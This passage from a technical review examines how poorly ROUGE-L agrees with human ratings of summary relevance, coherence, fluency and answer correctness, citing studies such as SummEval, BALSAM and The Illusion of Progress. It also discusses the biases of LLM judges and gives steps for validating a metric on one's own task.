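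The CNN references are the bullet points that accompany the articles on the website, and each XSum reference is the article's opening sentence, which the dataset's makers removed from the text. Nobody wrote these references as summaries of the whole article, so imitating them doesn't necessarily make a summary good.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, asked paid raters to score these references alongside summaries from ten language models and two fine-tuned ones. On XSum, the raters judged 37% of the references faithful to the article, compared with 97% of the summaries from Instruct Davinci, an instruction-trained GPT-3. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the references scored 3.94 out of 5 for relevance and Instruct Davinci scored 4.60.

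ROUGE-L agreed with people only where the references were reasonably good. At the system level, Kendall's tau between ROUGE-L and relevance was 0.72 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. On XSum, tau between ROUGE-L and faithfulness was −0.27, so systems closer to the references tended to be less faithful. BERTScore, which compares meanings, gave −0.23 in the same test, so the problem was not specific to word overlap.

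To test the explanation, Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers to summarise 100 of the articles. Raters judged 93% of the new summaries faithful, compared with 64% of the old references across both datasets. When the researchers recomputed ROUGE-L on XSum with the freelancers' summaries as references, its correlation with faithfulness changed from negative to clearly positive. Better references can therefore fix much of the problem, and writing a hundred of them is practical for most projects, since at 12 to 15 minutes each they take about three working days.

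The same study found that ROUGE-L unfairly favoured the fine-tuned models but was still useful for comparing the language models with each other. Among those, a ROUGE-L difference of more than 0.05 usually matched a difference in human ratings. Comparing systems of the same kind removes some of the errors that affect only one kind.

Human ratings also become a less reliable check on a metric when outputs are very good. In a blind comparison, readers liked the freelancers' summaries and Instruct Davinci's about equally. Their agreement with one another on which was better was close to chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement), so no metric could agree closely with all of their ratings.

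### BALSAM's 16,764 judgements

The largest recent test of ROUGE-L against human judgement is in Arabic. *BALSAM* (Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 78 tasks, at first scoring translation with BLEU and everything else with summary-level ROUGE-L. SILMA-9B, a small Arabic model, ranked first, well ahead of much larger models such as DeepSeek V3. The researchers found this implausible, so they had three judges rate the correctness of 22 models' answers to 254 questions on a scale from 0 to 3, for a total of 16,764 judgements.

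Ranking the models by the judges' ratings instead of ROUGE-L changed the order almost completely. SILMA-9B fell from 1st to 18th, and DeepSeek V3 rose from 16th to 4th. Over the 13 task categories, the Pearson correlation between ROUGE-L and the judges' average rating was 0.111. By category, it ranged from −0.509 for creative writing to 0.537 for sequence tagging (labelling the words of a sentence). It was −0.393 for summarisation, the task that ROUGE was designed for.

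Disagreement among the human judges is too small to explain such low figures. The average correlation between two judges was 0.75, so the average of three judges' scores has a reliability of 3 × 0.75 / (1 + 2 × 0.75) = 0.90. A perfect metric could therefore reach a correlation of about √0.90, or 0.95, with that average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as an LLM judge, reached 0.918 in the same comparison.

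Much of the trouble came from answer length. SILMA-9B gave short answers, while most of the other models wrote full sentences. If the reference is the single word *Paris*, a one-word answer has an F1 of 1, while a correct 25-word answer that includes *Paris* gets 2 × 1 / (1 + 25), or 0.08. Using Gemini to extract the short answer from each output before scoring raised the average correlation from 0.111 to 0.326, with most of the gain on tasks that have short answers. For summarisation, the correlation fell further, to −0.754. Arabic grammar adds to the problem because the definite article attaches to the noun, so *the book* does not match *book*.

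The published tables also show that a few bad systems can inflate a correlation. For summarisation, the 22 models' average ROUGE-L scores and average human ratings have a Pearson correlation of about 0.75, but this depends entirely on three models that the judges rated far below the others. Without them, the correlation over the remaining 19 is about −0.46. The paper's own figure of −0.393 probably reflects a different selection of models or texts. Either way, ROUGE-L scores were low for the worst models, but among the rest they tended to be higher for models that the judges rated lower.

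Al-Matham and colleagues dropped ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore and now rank models with the LLM judge alone. That seems right for a benchmark whose tasks and answer lengths vary so much.

### Results on other kinds of text

Later tests have mostly had similar results, although the size of the failure varies. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 metrics with human ratings on seven datasets. On SummEval, a set of news summaries by 23 older models, ROUGE-L reached a tau of 0.55, or agreement on about 78% of pairs. The overlap metrics failed badly on scientific papers and government reports. In a new set of 180 patent summaries, several models copied long passages word for word and had high ROUGE scores, but readers rated their summaries low for clarity.

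Code summaries are a similar case. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a literature review, describes a study in which ratings correlated at about 0.25 to 0.45 with BLEU and ROUGE, and at about 0.70 to 0.85 with measures that compare meaning. In another study in the review, on commit messages (the short notes that programmers attach to a change), people chose the language model's message as the best in 78% of cases, often over the human-written one. When the human-written reference is the weaker message, a closer match to it may well mean a worse message.

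### Where ROUGE still ranks systems correctly

The best recent evidence in the metric's favour comes from German law exams. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models solve exam cases and scored the answers with an LLM judge that followed the German grading rubric. On individual answers, ROUGE had a Pearson correlation of 0.69 with the judge's score, compared with 0.48 for BERTScore. At the system level, ROUGE's Spearman correlation was 0.88. The paper reports one ROUGE figure rather than one for each variant, so the result supports overlap metrics of this kind more than ROUGE-L in particular.

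The judge is itself a proxy, so the researchers also collected blind grades from human reviewers for 45 answers. The overlap metrics correlated well with these grades too, at about 0.72 for METEOR, a relative of ROUGE that accepts some synonyms. If anything, the judge gave less credit than the human reviewers did to answers that overlapped heavily with the reference, so a bias in the judge toward familiar wording doesn't explain the result.

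Nagl and colleagues attribute the agreement to the way German lawyers write. An exam answer states the rule, defines its terms, applies them to the facts and concludes, always in that order, and it cites particular statutes. Two good answers to the same case therefore share many phrases. Experts also wrote the reference solutions. These conditions are close to ideal for a measure of shared wording, but a CNN bullet list or a chatbot's free-form reply meets none of them.

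Even here ROUGE separates models only coarsely. The 12 models' average scores ranged widely, from 38 to 69 out of 100. According to the paper, ranking them by overlap would keep the broad tiers but differ from the judge's ranking in the middle. ROUGE-L can reasonably show that one system is far behind another when both answer in the same style and the references are good.

### Validating ROUGE-L on one's own task

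ROUGE-L's agreement with human readers depends so much on the task, the references and the systems that a published correlation is a weak substitute for a small test on one's own data. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (Mo, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example to follow. The system in the paper reads vehicle warranty claims and recommends a repair. People scored its recommendations against what the technician had done, using a six-step scale from 0 to 1 with a written description of each step. A score of 0.8, for example, means the recommendation covers most of the right actions with only minor omissions. The researchers compared nine automatic metrics with these scores.

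ROUGE-L was not among the nine measures, but it is closely related to edit-distance similarity, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Edit-distance similarity had a Spearman correlation of 0.655 with the human scores. A comparison of sentence meanings reached 0.733 and an LLM judge 0.724, and the researchers used those two for the rest of their work.

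The same approach works for ROUGE-L:

1. Name one quality, such as content coverage, and write a scale that describes each step. A single rating for "quality" mixes several things and makes a low correlation hard to interpret.
2. Take the outputs from the systems that are really under comparison, with every system answering the same inputs. Adding an obviously weak system will raise the correlation without making the metric any better.
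3. Have two or three suitable people rate the outputs without seeing which system wrote them or what ROUGE-L gave them. Calculate how well the raters agree, because that limits how well any metric can do.
4. Fix the ROUGE-L settings and score the same outputs. Also score them with one rival metric and with plain length in words. If length predicts the ratings as well as ROUGE-L does, the overlap adds nothing.
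5. Calculate the agreement at the level of the decision. Choosing between two systems calls for a comparison of those two, and filtering single texts calls for an instance-level correlation.
6. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling inputs, not outputs, since several outputs for the same document are not independent.
7. Decide in advance what result would be good enough, and repeat the test when a new kind of model or a new set of references comes in.

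An LLM judge that replaces the raters in step 3 also needs to be checked. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) examined over 94,000 LLM judgements between human and machine summaries. Nearly every model tested chose the machine summaries more often as their word overlap with the human ones fell. Using such a judge to validate an overlap metric could build this bias into the result. In the law study, the LLM judge also agreed less with human reviewers on answers written by language models (0.64) than on those written by people (0.76).

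A small invented example shows why steps 2 and 5 matter. Systems A, B and C each summarise four documents, and readers rate the summaries from 1 to 5:

| Document | A: rating | A: ROUGE-L | B: rating | B: ROUGE-L | C: rating | C: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.42 | 5 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.44 | 4 | 0.41 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.36 | 4 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.38 | 5 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.19 |
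| Mean | 4.0 | 0.40 | 4.5 | 0.38 | 1.5 | 0.19 |

The Pearson correlation between ROUGE-L and the human ratings is 0.97 over the three system averages and 0.89 over all 12 summaries. Nearly all of this agreement comes from system C, whose summaries are so poor that almost any metric would score them low. Over the eight summaries by A and B alone, the correlation is 0.06.

ROUGE-L does just as poorly when A and B are compared directly. Readers prefer B on documents 1, 3 and 4 and A on document 2. ROUGE-L scores match those preferences only on documents 2 and 3, and their averages are higher for A, the system that readers like less. On this evidence, ROUGE-L could help detect if a later version of the summariser became as bad as C, but the choice between A and B should rest on the ratings.

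Four documents are far too few for a real test. With 100 independent summaries, a measured instance-level correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 0.55, and 400 summaries narrow it to about 0.31 to 0.48. Comparisons of two systems need similar sample sizes. If ROUGE-L picks the summary that readers prefer in 60 of 100 pairs, the 95% interval is about 50% to 70%, so it may do no better than chance.

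## Judging fluency and coherence

ROUGE-L does not reliably measure fluency or coherence, two separate qualities that a text needs to read well. People often follow Lin in using it to judge how well a text reads because it gives credit only for words that appear in the same order as in the reference.

Most later studies use the definitions in *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), a collection of human ratings of news summaries. Under these definitions, formatting problems, capitalization errors, sentence fragments and bad grammar are all faults of fluency. A coherent summary builds from one sentence to the next and "should not just be a heap of related information".

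A text can be fluent without being coherent. *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) includes a machine summary of an article about the footballer Harry Kane. The summary mentions his nomination for two awards, then his "release" from the awards ceremony, then his appearance in an animation, and nothing connects the three. Experts gave it the highest possible rating for fluency and the lowest for coherence. Its ROUGE-L score was 0.42, higher than the average score of many systems in SummEval.

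Readers can judge fluency and coherence without a reference. ROUGE-L measures only how closely a text matches a reference, so it can reflect these qualities only where texts that resemble the reference also read better.

### Word order within a sentence

ROUGE-L penalises jumbled words, but it can penalise missing words much less. Take the reference *the drug did not reduce deaths in the trial*. The broken sentence *drug not reduce deaths trial* has five words, all of which match the reference in order, so its F1 is 2 × 5 / (9 + 5) = 10/14, or 0.71. The fluent sentence *mortality was unchanged among patients who took it* shares no words with the reference and scores 0.

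Common settings hide further errors. Google's default tokeniser lowercases all text, which hides wrong capitals, and stemming hides faulty word endings. *Beyond N-Grams* tests metrics on deliberately damaged texts. One example changes *The athletes are preparing for the championship* to *The athlete be prepare for the championship*. The damaged sentence scores 0.57 without stemming, because four of its seven words match, and 0.86 with Porter stemming, because every word except *be* matches.

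### The order of sentences

Coherence depends heavily on sentence order, but rearranging a candidate's sentences doesn't change its summary-level ROUGE-L (rougeLsum) score. For each reference sentence, the program pools the matches from all candidate sentences, and the pool is the same whatever order those sentences are in. The text lengths and the limit on how often a candidate word can count don't change either.

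Here is a summary with its last sentence moved to the front:

- Reference: *The river flooded the town. Residents fled to the school. The school later closed.*
- Candidate: *The school later closed. The river flooded the town. Residents fled to the school.*

The candidate is confusing because *later* has nothing to refer back to, but its summary-level ROUGE-L score is 1.0. Plain ROUGE-L, which treats the whole text as one sentence, matches only the ten words of the first two reference sentences, so recall, precision and F1 are all 10/14, or 0.71.

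Plain ROUGE-L does penalise the rearrangement, but it would penalise a harmless one too. Suppose the reference is *The town lost power. Two roads closed. No one was hurt.* These facts read equally well in any order, but moving the last sentence to the front cuts plain ROUGE-L to 7/11, or 0.64, which is lower than the score of the confusing summary about the river. In *SMART*, Amplayo, Liu and colleagues (2022) propose a metric that matches whole sentences instead of words. They attribute ROUGE's poor performance on coherence in long outputs to its sensitivity to shuffled information.

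### Correlations for each quality

SummEval (Fabbri et al.) provides human ratings for checking the claim. It contains 17 sets of summaries that 16 models wrote for the same 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence, relevance (whether it selects the important content) and consistency (whether it agrees with the article's facts).

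The table shows how ROUGE-L correlates with the expert ratings in three calculations. Fabbri and colleagues compared system averages, using 11 references per article. Amplayo and colleagues recomputed the system-level figures for 16 systems with Google's package and no sentence splitting. Zhong and colleagues looked at individual summaries.

| Quality | Systems, Kendall's tau (11 references) | Systems, Kendall's tau (recomputed) | Single summaries, Spearman |
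|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.074 | 0.117 | 0.128 |
| Consistency | 0.147 | 0.117 | 0.115 |
| Fluency | 0.258 | 0.259 | 0.105 |
| Relevance | 0.235 | 0.350 | 0.311 |

A tau of 0.074 means that ROUGE-L and the experts put 54% of the pairs of systems in the same order, when chance alone would give 50%. With 17 systems, a tau below about 0.35 could easily be due to chance, and none of the figures in the first column comes close to that. For single summaries, ROUGE-L correlates weakly with relevance and hardly at all with the other three qualities.

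The table's columns all reflect one set of ratings, so they don't confirm one another independently. The ROUGE-L row in *G-EVAL*, a later paper on LLM judges, isn't independent confirmation either, because it matches the figures by Zhong and colleagues to the third decimal. Nguyen and colleagues reported a much higher tau of 0.55 for ROUGE-L on SummEval. That is weak evidence that ROUGE-L captures fluency or coherence, because with so few systems, a different choice of references, settings or ratings can change tau a great deal.

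ROUGE-1, which ignores word order, did better than ROUGE-L on both qualities. Fabbri and colleagues calculated a tau of 0.25 for coherence and 0.52 for fluency with ROUGE-1, against 0.07 and 0.26 with ROUGE-L. ROUGE-W, which rewards unbroken runs of words, had a tau of 0 for coherence. If matching words in order captured how well a text reads, ROUGE-L and ROUGE-W should have done better than ROUGE-1. The number of repeated words in a summary also tracked coherence better than any version of ROUGE, with a tau of −0.38, so summaries with more repetition tended to get lower ratings.

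A few of the systems show how this happens:

| System | ROUGE-L | Coherence (1–5) | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAD-3 | 0.361 | 4.16 | 4.94 |
| Pointer Generator | 0.360 | 3.29 | 4.79 |
| Improve-abs | 0.373 | 2.28 | 3.65 |
| Fast-abs-rl | 0.381 | 2.38 | 4.50 |
| Bottom-Up | 0.382 | 2.73 | 4.42 |

LEAD-3 copies the first three sentences of the article. A journalist wrote them to follow one another, so its summaries are coherent. The three systems with the lowest coherence ratings in the study all have higher ROUGE-L scores than LEAD-3. One of them, Fast-abs-rl, was trained with ROUGE-L as a reward.

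ROUGE-L's performance on fluency is defensible because there was little difference to detect, with 13 of the 17 systems averaging above 4.7. This applies even more to current models, which seldom write ungrammatical English. The same defense doesn't work for coherence, where the averages ran from 2.28 to 4.18 and the system-level agreement was weakest.

The references are part of the problem, as they were for relevance and faithfulness. Experts rated the CNN and Daily Mail references at only 3.26 for coherence, because the dataset joins separate bullet points into one text. Twelve of the 17 systems had higher coherence ratings than the references ROUGE-L compared them to. When Amplayo and colleagues replaced these references with the best-rated system's summaries, the correlation between a reference-only version of their metric and coherence rose from −0.10 to 0.37. This overstates the gain,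 because the best-rated system's summaries then match the references perfectly.

The results on other kinds of text are only slightly better. Zhong and colleagues tested ROUGE-L on chatbot replies, where it had a Spearman correlation of 0.20 with coherence and 0.15 with naturalness, a quality close to fluency. Its correlation with naturalness was 0.19 for short descriptions of hotels and 0.17 for those of restaurants. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), an earlier study of news summaries, found that ROUGE tracked fluency and coherence especially poorly for systems that copy sentences from the article.

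### When weak systems fail at everything

ROUGE-L can track fluency across systems if the ones that write broken sentences also tend to select content badly. A low score can then indicate both problems. Whether this pattern holds depends on which systems are being compared.

*Mind the Gap* (Conroy and Dang, 2008) compares ratings of information and language quality from the DUC contests of 2005 to 2007, in which systems answered a question by summarizing 25 to 50 news articles in up to 250 words. Assessors rated each summary on five language questions (grammar, repetition, clear reference, focus, and structure and coherence) and separately on how much useful information it gave. In 2005, the correlation across systems between the information rating and the rating for structure and coherence was 0.08. When Conroy and Dang pooled the systems with the human summary writers, it rose to 0.91,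 because people were much better than machines at both.

They also found that when systems cut off their last sentence at the word limit, human ratings fell but ROUGE scores barely changed. In 2007, the 15 systems that ended with a complete sentence had higher ratings than the 17 that ended with a fragment, both for grammar (3.88 against 3.24) and for information (2.79 against 2.46). The two groups' average ROUGE-2 scores were 0.098 and 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain. Conroy and Dang got similar results with two other ROUGE-type measures. They did not report this comparison for ROUGE-L, but a missing half-sentence in a 250-word summary would probably have as little effect on it.

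The same paper contains the best evidence for the reply. In 2006, assessors also gave each summary an overall rating for both content and readability, and ROUGE-L predicted this rating better than any other single version of ROUGE, with a correlation of 0.854 across systems. This is a strong correlation, though somewhat inflated because the calculation left out random trials in which the correlation was not statistically significant. Most of the correlation was probably due to content. Combining several ROUGE scores with the human ratings for grammar and focus raised it to 0.894, so the ROUGE scores had missed something about how the summaries read.

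Steen and Markert (2022), in *How to Find Strong Summary Coherence Measures?*, show that a system-level correlation can mean very little. They scored the SummEval summaries by counting capital letters, a measure unrelated to coherence. Its tau with human coherence ratings was 0.42, higher than for any metric in the original study. Only three of the 17 systems produced capital letters, and those three happened to be fairly good. When Steen and Markert broke the many ties at random, the tau fell to 0.23, still well above the 0.07 for ROUGE-L. A score that only marked whether a system used a pretrained language model reached 0.58, or 0.37 with ties broken.

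Both of these false measures failed when Steen and Markert compared summaries by the same system. With ties broken, the average tau within a system was −0.03 for capital letters and 0.01 for the type of model. A human rater reached 0.75 on the same test. Fewer than 6% of the pairs in an ordinary summary-level correlation on SummEval compare two summaries by one system, so the usual figures hardly test whether a measure can pick the most coherent of several drafts from a single model.

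Human ratings of different qualities tend to rise and fall together, so a metric can look good at measuring all of them. Ernst, Shapira and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Examining Summarization Evaluation across Multiple Quality Criteria*, found that some of the high correlations between metrics and human ratings are spurious. ROUGE is also least useful when people most need a metric, which is when systems have similar scores. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, put its correlation with human judgement near 0 for such systems.

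### Asking people about one quality at a time

Human ratings are still the most direct way to measure fluency and coherence, but they depend heavily on who the raters are. In SummEval, the correlation between average crowdworker and expert ratings was close to 0. The crowdworkers tended to give similar marks for all four qualities, as though rating the summary as a whole. Experts rated one summary containing the phrase "camera camera camera" 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency. Crowdworkers gave it 2.8 and 3.2, partly treating a language fault as a factual one.

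Even experts need some practice together before their ratings agree. The three experts in SummEval, who had all written about summarisation, began with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41, lower than the crowdworkers' 0.49. They then reviewed the cases where one expert differed from the others by more than two points, and alpha rose to 0.71. They could see one another's scores in this second round, so some of the improvement may be conformity. They still disagreed most about coherence and relevance. A practical compromise is to discuss disagreements on a small practice set and then rate the real outputs independently.

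The DUC assessors rated a summary's language before its information, so that their opinion of the content was less likely to affect the language score, and other raters can do the same. People should not rate references they wrote, since the DUC assessors gave their own summaries significantly higher marks than other people's (4.88 against 4.61 in 2005). Conroy and Dang concluded that the assessors' standards changed between years, so a team that rates a new system months after an old one should have people rate some of the old outputs again alongside the new ones.

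### Trained evaluators and LLM judges

Automatic evaluators that score a particular quality do much better than ROUGE-L. Zhong and colleagues built one, UniEval, by training a language model to answer questions such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" Its score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". For training, they damaged good summaries, replacing a sentence with one from a similar summary to harm coherence, and repeating, deleting or shuffling a run of words to harm fluency. On individual SummEval summaries, UniEval had a Spearman correlation of 0.575 with coherence and 0.449 with fluency, compared with 0.128 and 0.105 for ROUGE-L. It gave the Harry Kane summary 0.92 for fluency and 0.04 for coherence, close to the experts' ratings.

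*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter et al., 2023) got similar results from GPT-4 without training it for the task. The prompt defines one quality, and the model writes its own list of steps for checking it, then fills in a form with a score from 1 to 5. Most scores would be whole numbers, with many ties, so *G-EVAL* averages 20 sampled answers. The correlation with human ratings was 0.582 for coherence and 0.506 for fluency. Both methods use the article or the conversation and need no reference for these qualities.

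These figures are far better than those of ROUGE-L but well below human agreement. GPT-4's tau for coherence was 0.46, while Steen and Markert got 0.81 when they compared the least typical of the three SummEval experts with the other two. The two calculations differ in detail, and the experts had seen one another's scores, so the real gap is probably smaller.

An LLM judge's results also depend on the prompt. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) reports Pearson correlations of 0.62 for fluency and 0.57 for coherence with GPT-4 as the judge. When the judge was not GPT-4, correlations for coherence ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 across ten variants of the prompt, some of which asked only for a score and others for an explanation before or after it. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) found a mistake in the published G-EVAL prompt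 for fluency. It asked for a score from 1 to 3 and used different criteria from those of the human raters, who had scored from 1 to 5. This mismatch significantly lowered the correlation when the model analysed the text before rating it. The judge should therefore get the same instructions and scale as the people whose ratings it is supposed to match.

### The reliability of LLM judges in 2026

Recent studies disagree about how far LLM judges can replace human raters. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), drawing on a literature review, concludes that well-prompted judges agree with people on subjective questions at least as well as people agree with one another. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found about that level of agreement when three people and an LLM judge used the same rubrics, which included coherence. But *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*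 (2026) cites work showing that agreement varies with the task and the human raters' expertise, and that only the largest models reach good agreement. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) notes that the well-known early validations don't establish that smaller models run on a user's own computer are equally reliable.

Part of the disagreement comes from how studies measure agreement. If two raters each choose the first of two texts 70% of the time, they will agree on 58% of pairs by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, including leading models from April 2026, on about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot answers, kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than simple agreement for every judge. A judge's rank could also change by up to 14 places from one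 benchmark to another, so a good result on chatbot answers doesn't help much in choosing a judge of summaries.

Repeatable scores are not necessarily accurate either. Two judges in commercial use from the same audit gave almost identical results when the researchers repeated the test (reliability above 0.95), but showed severe position bias, meaning that the order of the two texts affected which one they chose. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a judge agreed with its own earlier decision 86% of the time, while different judges agreed with one another only 76% of the time. The choice of judge may therefore matter more than random variation within one judge. Averaging many runs of one judge does not remove a bias present in every run.

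Agreement among several LLM judges can be misleading too. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that includes grammar, three LLM judges and three people rated 300 items. The LLM judges agreed more closely than the people did, with an alpha of 0.82 against 0.69, but they scored items about 0.3 points lower than people did for languages with more online text and about the same for languages with little. This offset hardly matters when comparing two systems in one language, but it would distort a comparison of one system's grammar across languages.

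The most serious problem with using LLM judges for text quality is that they tend to prefer machine-written prose. Liu and colleagues tested their GPT-4 judge on news articles that Zhang and colleagues had given to freelance writers to summarize. It gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores than the freelancers' summaries, even for articles where human readers preferred the freelancers' work. Readers disagreed so much about these pairs that their preferences are an unreliable standard, but the judge favored GPT-3.5 on average whichever summaries readers preferred. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites later work that links this kind of preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, not only to whether the judge's own model family wrote it, so choosing a judge from another company is only a partial remedy. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the judge's scores exceeded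 human scores by 0.33 for texts written with GPT models and by 0.15 for texts written with Claude models, although the difference between the two could be due to chance.

Oliva and colleagues warned that LLM judges may reward length and polish over substance. The concern about length seems to have eased, since Norman and colleagues found only a very small preference for longer answers (below 0.011) in all 21 judges they tested, though they used a single prompt for comparing pairs. The concern about polish still matters here, because a judge may overrate the coherence of a smoothly written but disorganised text.

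Some of these biases are easy to reduce. Position bias can be removed by scoring each text in its own prompt, or by running each comparison in both orders and keeping only the decisions that don't change. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes evidence that a panel of small judges from different model families can follow human ratings better than one large judge. A team that compares human writing with machine writing should still rely on human raters, because LLM judges' preference for machine text directly affects that comparison.

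Damaging a text on purpose is an easy way to test a measure of fluency or coherence. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* uses 18 kinds of damage, four of which a simple program can produce: swapping sentences, swapping words, misspelling words and deleting sentences. A useful measure should lower the score for the quality that was damaged and leave the other scores roughly unchanged. In the summary about the river, moving the last sentence to the front should lower the coherence score but not the fluency score. Summary-level ROUGE-L fails this test because it stays at 1.0.

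A measure that can tell original texts from shuffled ones may still fail to measure coherence. *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021) describes a model that did this with 97.8% accuracy, but suggests that it had probably learned to recognise shuffling instead of coherence. Steen and Markert found that most models trained on shuffled texts did poorly on real summaries. Incoherent machine summaries seldom have their sentences in random order. More often, a sentence refers to someone the summary has not introduced, or two statements have no clear connection. The final test of a measure should therefore use real outputs with human ratings.

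## Judging whether a differently worded answer is correct

ROUGE-L can score a false answer far above a true one, because a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning while the rest of the wording stays the same. Here are four candidates for the drug trial, where the reference is *the drug did not reduce deaths in the trial*:

| Candidate | Same meaning? | Words matched in order | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
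| The drug did reduce deaths in the trial | No | 8 | 16/17 = 0.94 |
| The drug did not increase deaths in the trial | No | 8 | 16/18 = 0.89 |
| Deaths in the trial did not fall with the drug | Yes | 4 | 8/19 = 0.42 |
| Patients given the medicine died just as often | Yes | 1 | 2/17 = 0.12 |

F1 counts every word equally, so dropping *not* lowers the score as much as dropping *the*. A candidate that leaves out one word of an m-word reference scores 2(m − 1)/(2m − 1), so the penalty shrinks as texts get longer. If the reference has 50 words, a candidate that omits only *not* still scores 0.99.

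Moving the pass mark doesn't help here. Any mark low enough to accept the two faithful candidates also accepts the two false ones.

### The 0.3 rule

Studies with thousands of answers need to mark each one right or wrong, and many do this by applying a cut-off to ROUGE-L. The common rule counts an answer as correct if it scores above 0.3 against the reference. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) credits the rule to *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023).

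Kuhn and colleagues measured how unsure a language model is of its answer by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping those that mean the same, and calculating the entropy of the groups, which is high when the probability is spread over many meanings. Suppose a model gives the capital of France as *Paris* with probability 0.5, *It's Paris* with 0.4 and *London* with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers, but 0.33 if the first two count as one. A smaller language model decides whether two answers belong together by checking whether each implies the other, given the question. The researchers labelled 300 answers by hand and found that this check was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

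The method itself handles paraphrase carefully. But to test whether high entropy predicts wrong answers, the researchers also had to identify the wrong answers, and they used word overlap to do it.

McCabe and colleagues decided against the rule in their own experiments. They argue that a suitable cut-off depends on the dataset and the model, because some datasets have very short references and some models write more than others without being any less correct. Overlap also misses equivalents such as acronyms, so *WHO* scores 0 against *World Health Organization*.

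Some researchers report more than one cut-off. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) gives results for 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. For one small model, the score of one uncertainty measure rises from 0.647 to 0.708 as the cut-off goes from 0.3 to 1.0, while another stays between 0.516 and 0.538. Reporting several cut-offs helps show whether a comparison depends on the choice, but an answer still has to share wording with the reference to pass any of the three.

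### The length limit

Under the 0.3 rule, any answer longer than about 5.7 times the reference fails, even if it contains the whole reference. F1 is 2L/(m + n), where L is the number of matched words and m and n are the word counts of the reference and the answer. Since L can't exceed m, the score is at most 2m/(m + n), which is above 0.3 only when n is less than 17m/3.

Many question sets have references of one or two words, so the limit is tight. If the reference is *Paris*, the answer *The capital of France is Paris* has six words, scores 2/7, or 0.29, and fails. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), the most detailed study of the rule, gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference is *1813*, and the model's answer, a correct 12-word sentence that names Jane Austen and ends with the year, scores 2/13, or 0.15.

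The score is also 0.29 in the reverse case, where the reference is the full sentence about France and the answer is just *Paris*.

For a general cut-off T, the longest answer that can pass is (2 − T)/T times the length of the reference. The table includes the 0.375 that Sadrieh used, and counts a score equal to the cut-off as a pass:

| Cut-off | Longest answer, as a multiple of the reference | Longest answer for a one-word reference | *23 episodes* for *24 episodes* |
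|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 5 words | passes |
| 0.375 | 4.3 | 4 words | passes |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 words | passes |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 word | fails |

The last column is another example from *The Illusion of Progress*. The question asks how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* had, and an answer with the wrong number scores 0.5 because the word *episodes* matches. Similarly, *John Adams* scores 0.8 against *John Quincy Adams*, a different president. A cut-off of 1.0 rejects both errors, but it also rejects the correct answer *It's Paris*.

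The rule therefore too often rejects long correct answers and accepts short wrong ones. Which error is more common depends on how long the model's answers are.

### Two hundred answers with human labels

*The Illusion of Progress* comes from researchers who study hallucinations, the fluent but false answers that language models sometimes give. They tested two models with downloadable weights, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on 3,610 questions from real Google searches (NQ-Open), 3,842 trivia questions (TriviaQA) and 4,150 questions from SQuAD, which tend to be longer. They told the models to answer as briefly as possible.

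The researchers then marked every answer using both ROUGE-L F1 with the 0.3 cut-off and an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini. The judge received the question, the reference and the answer, and chose between "correct", "incorrect" and "refuse". The researchers counted refusals as wrong.

As a check on the two methods, three people each labeled the same 200 of Mistral's answers to the Google questions. They agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.799). The judge's agreement with them was 0.723, and ROUGE-L's was 0.142.

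These agreement figures appear to be Cohen's kappa. The paper prints summary figures only, but these counts reproduce all of them:

| Verdict | People said wrong (70) | People said right (130) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L rejected | 67 | 100 |
| ROUGE-L accepted | 3 | 30 |
| Judge rejected | 67 | 24 |
| Judge accepted | 3 | 106 |

ROUGE-L agreed with the human verdict on 97 of the 200 answers, and the judge agreed on 173. Both caught nearly all the wrong answers, but they differed on the correct ones, where ROUGE-L rejected 100 of 130. As a detector of wrong answers, ROUGE-L had a precision of 0.401 and a recall of 0.957.

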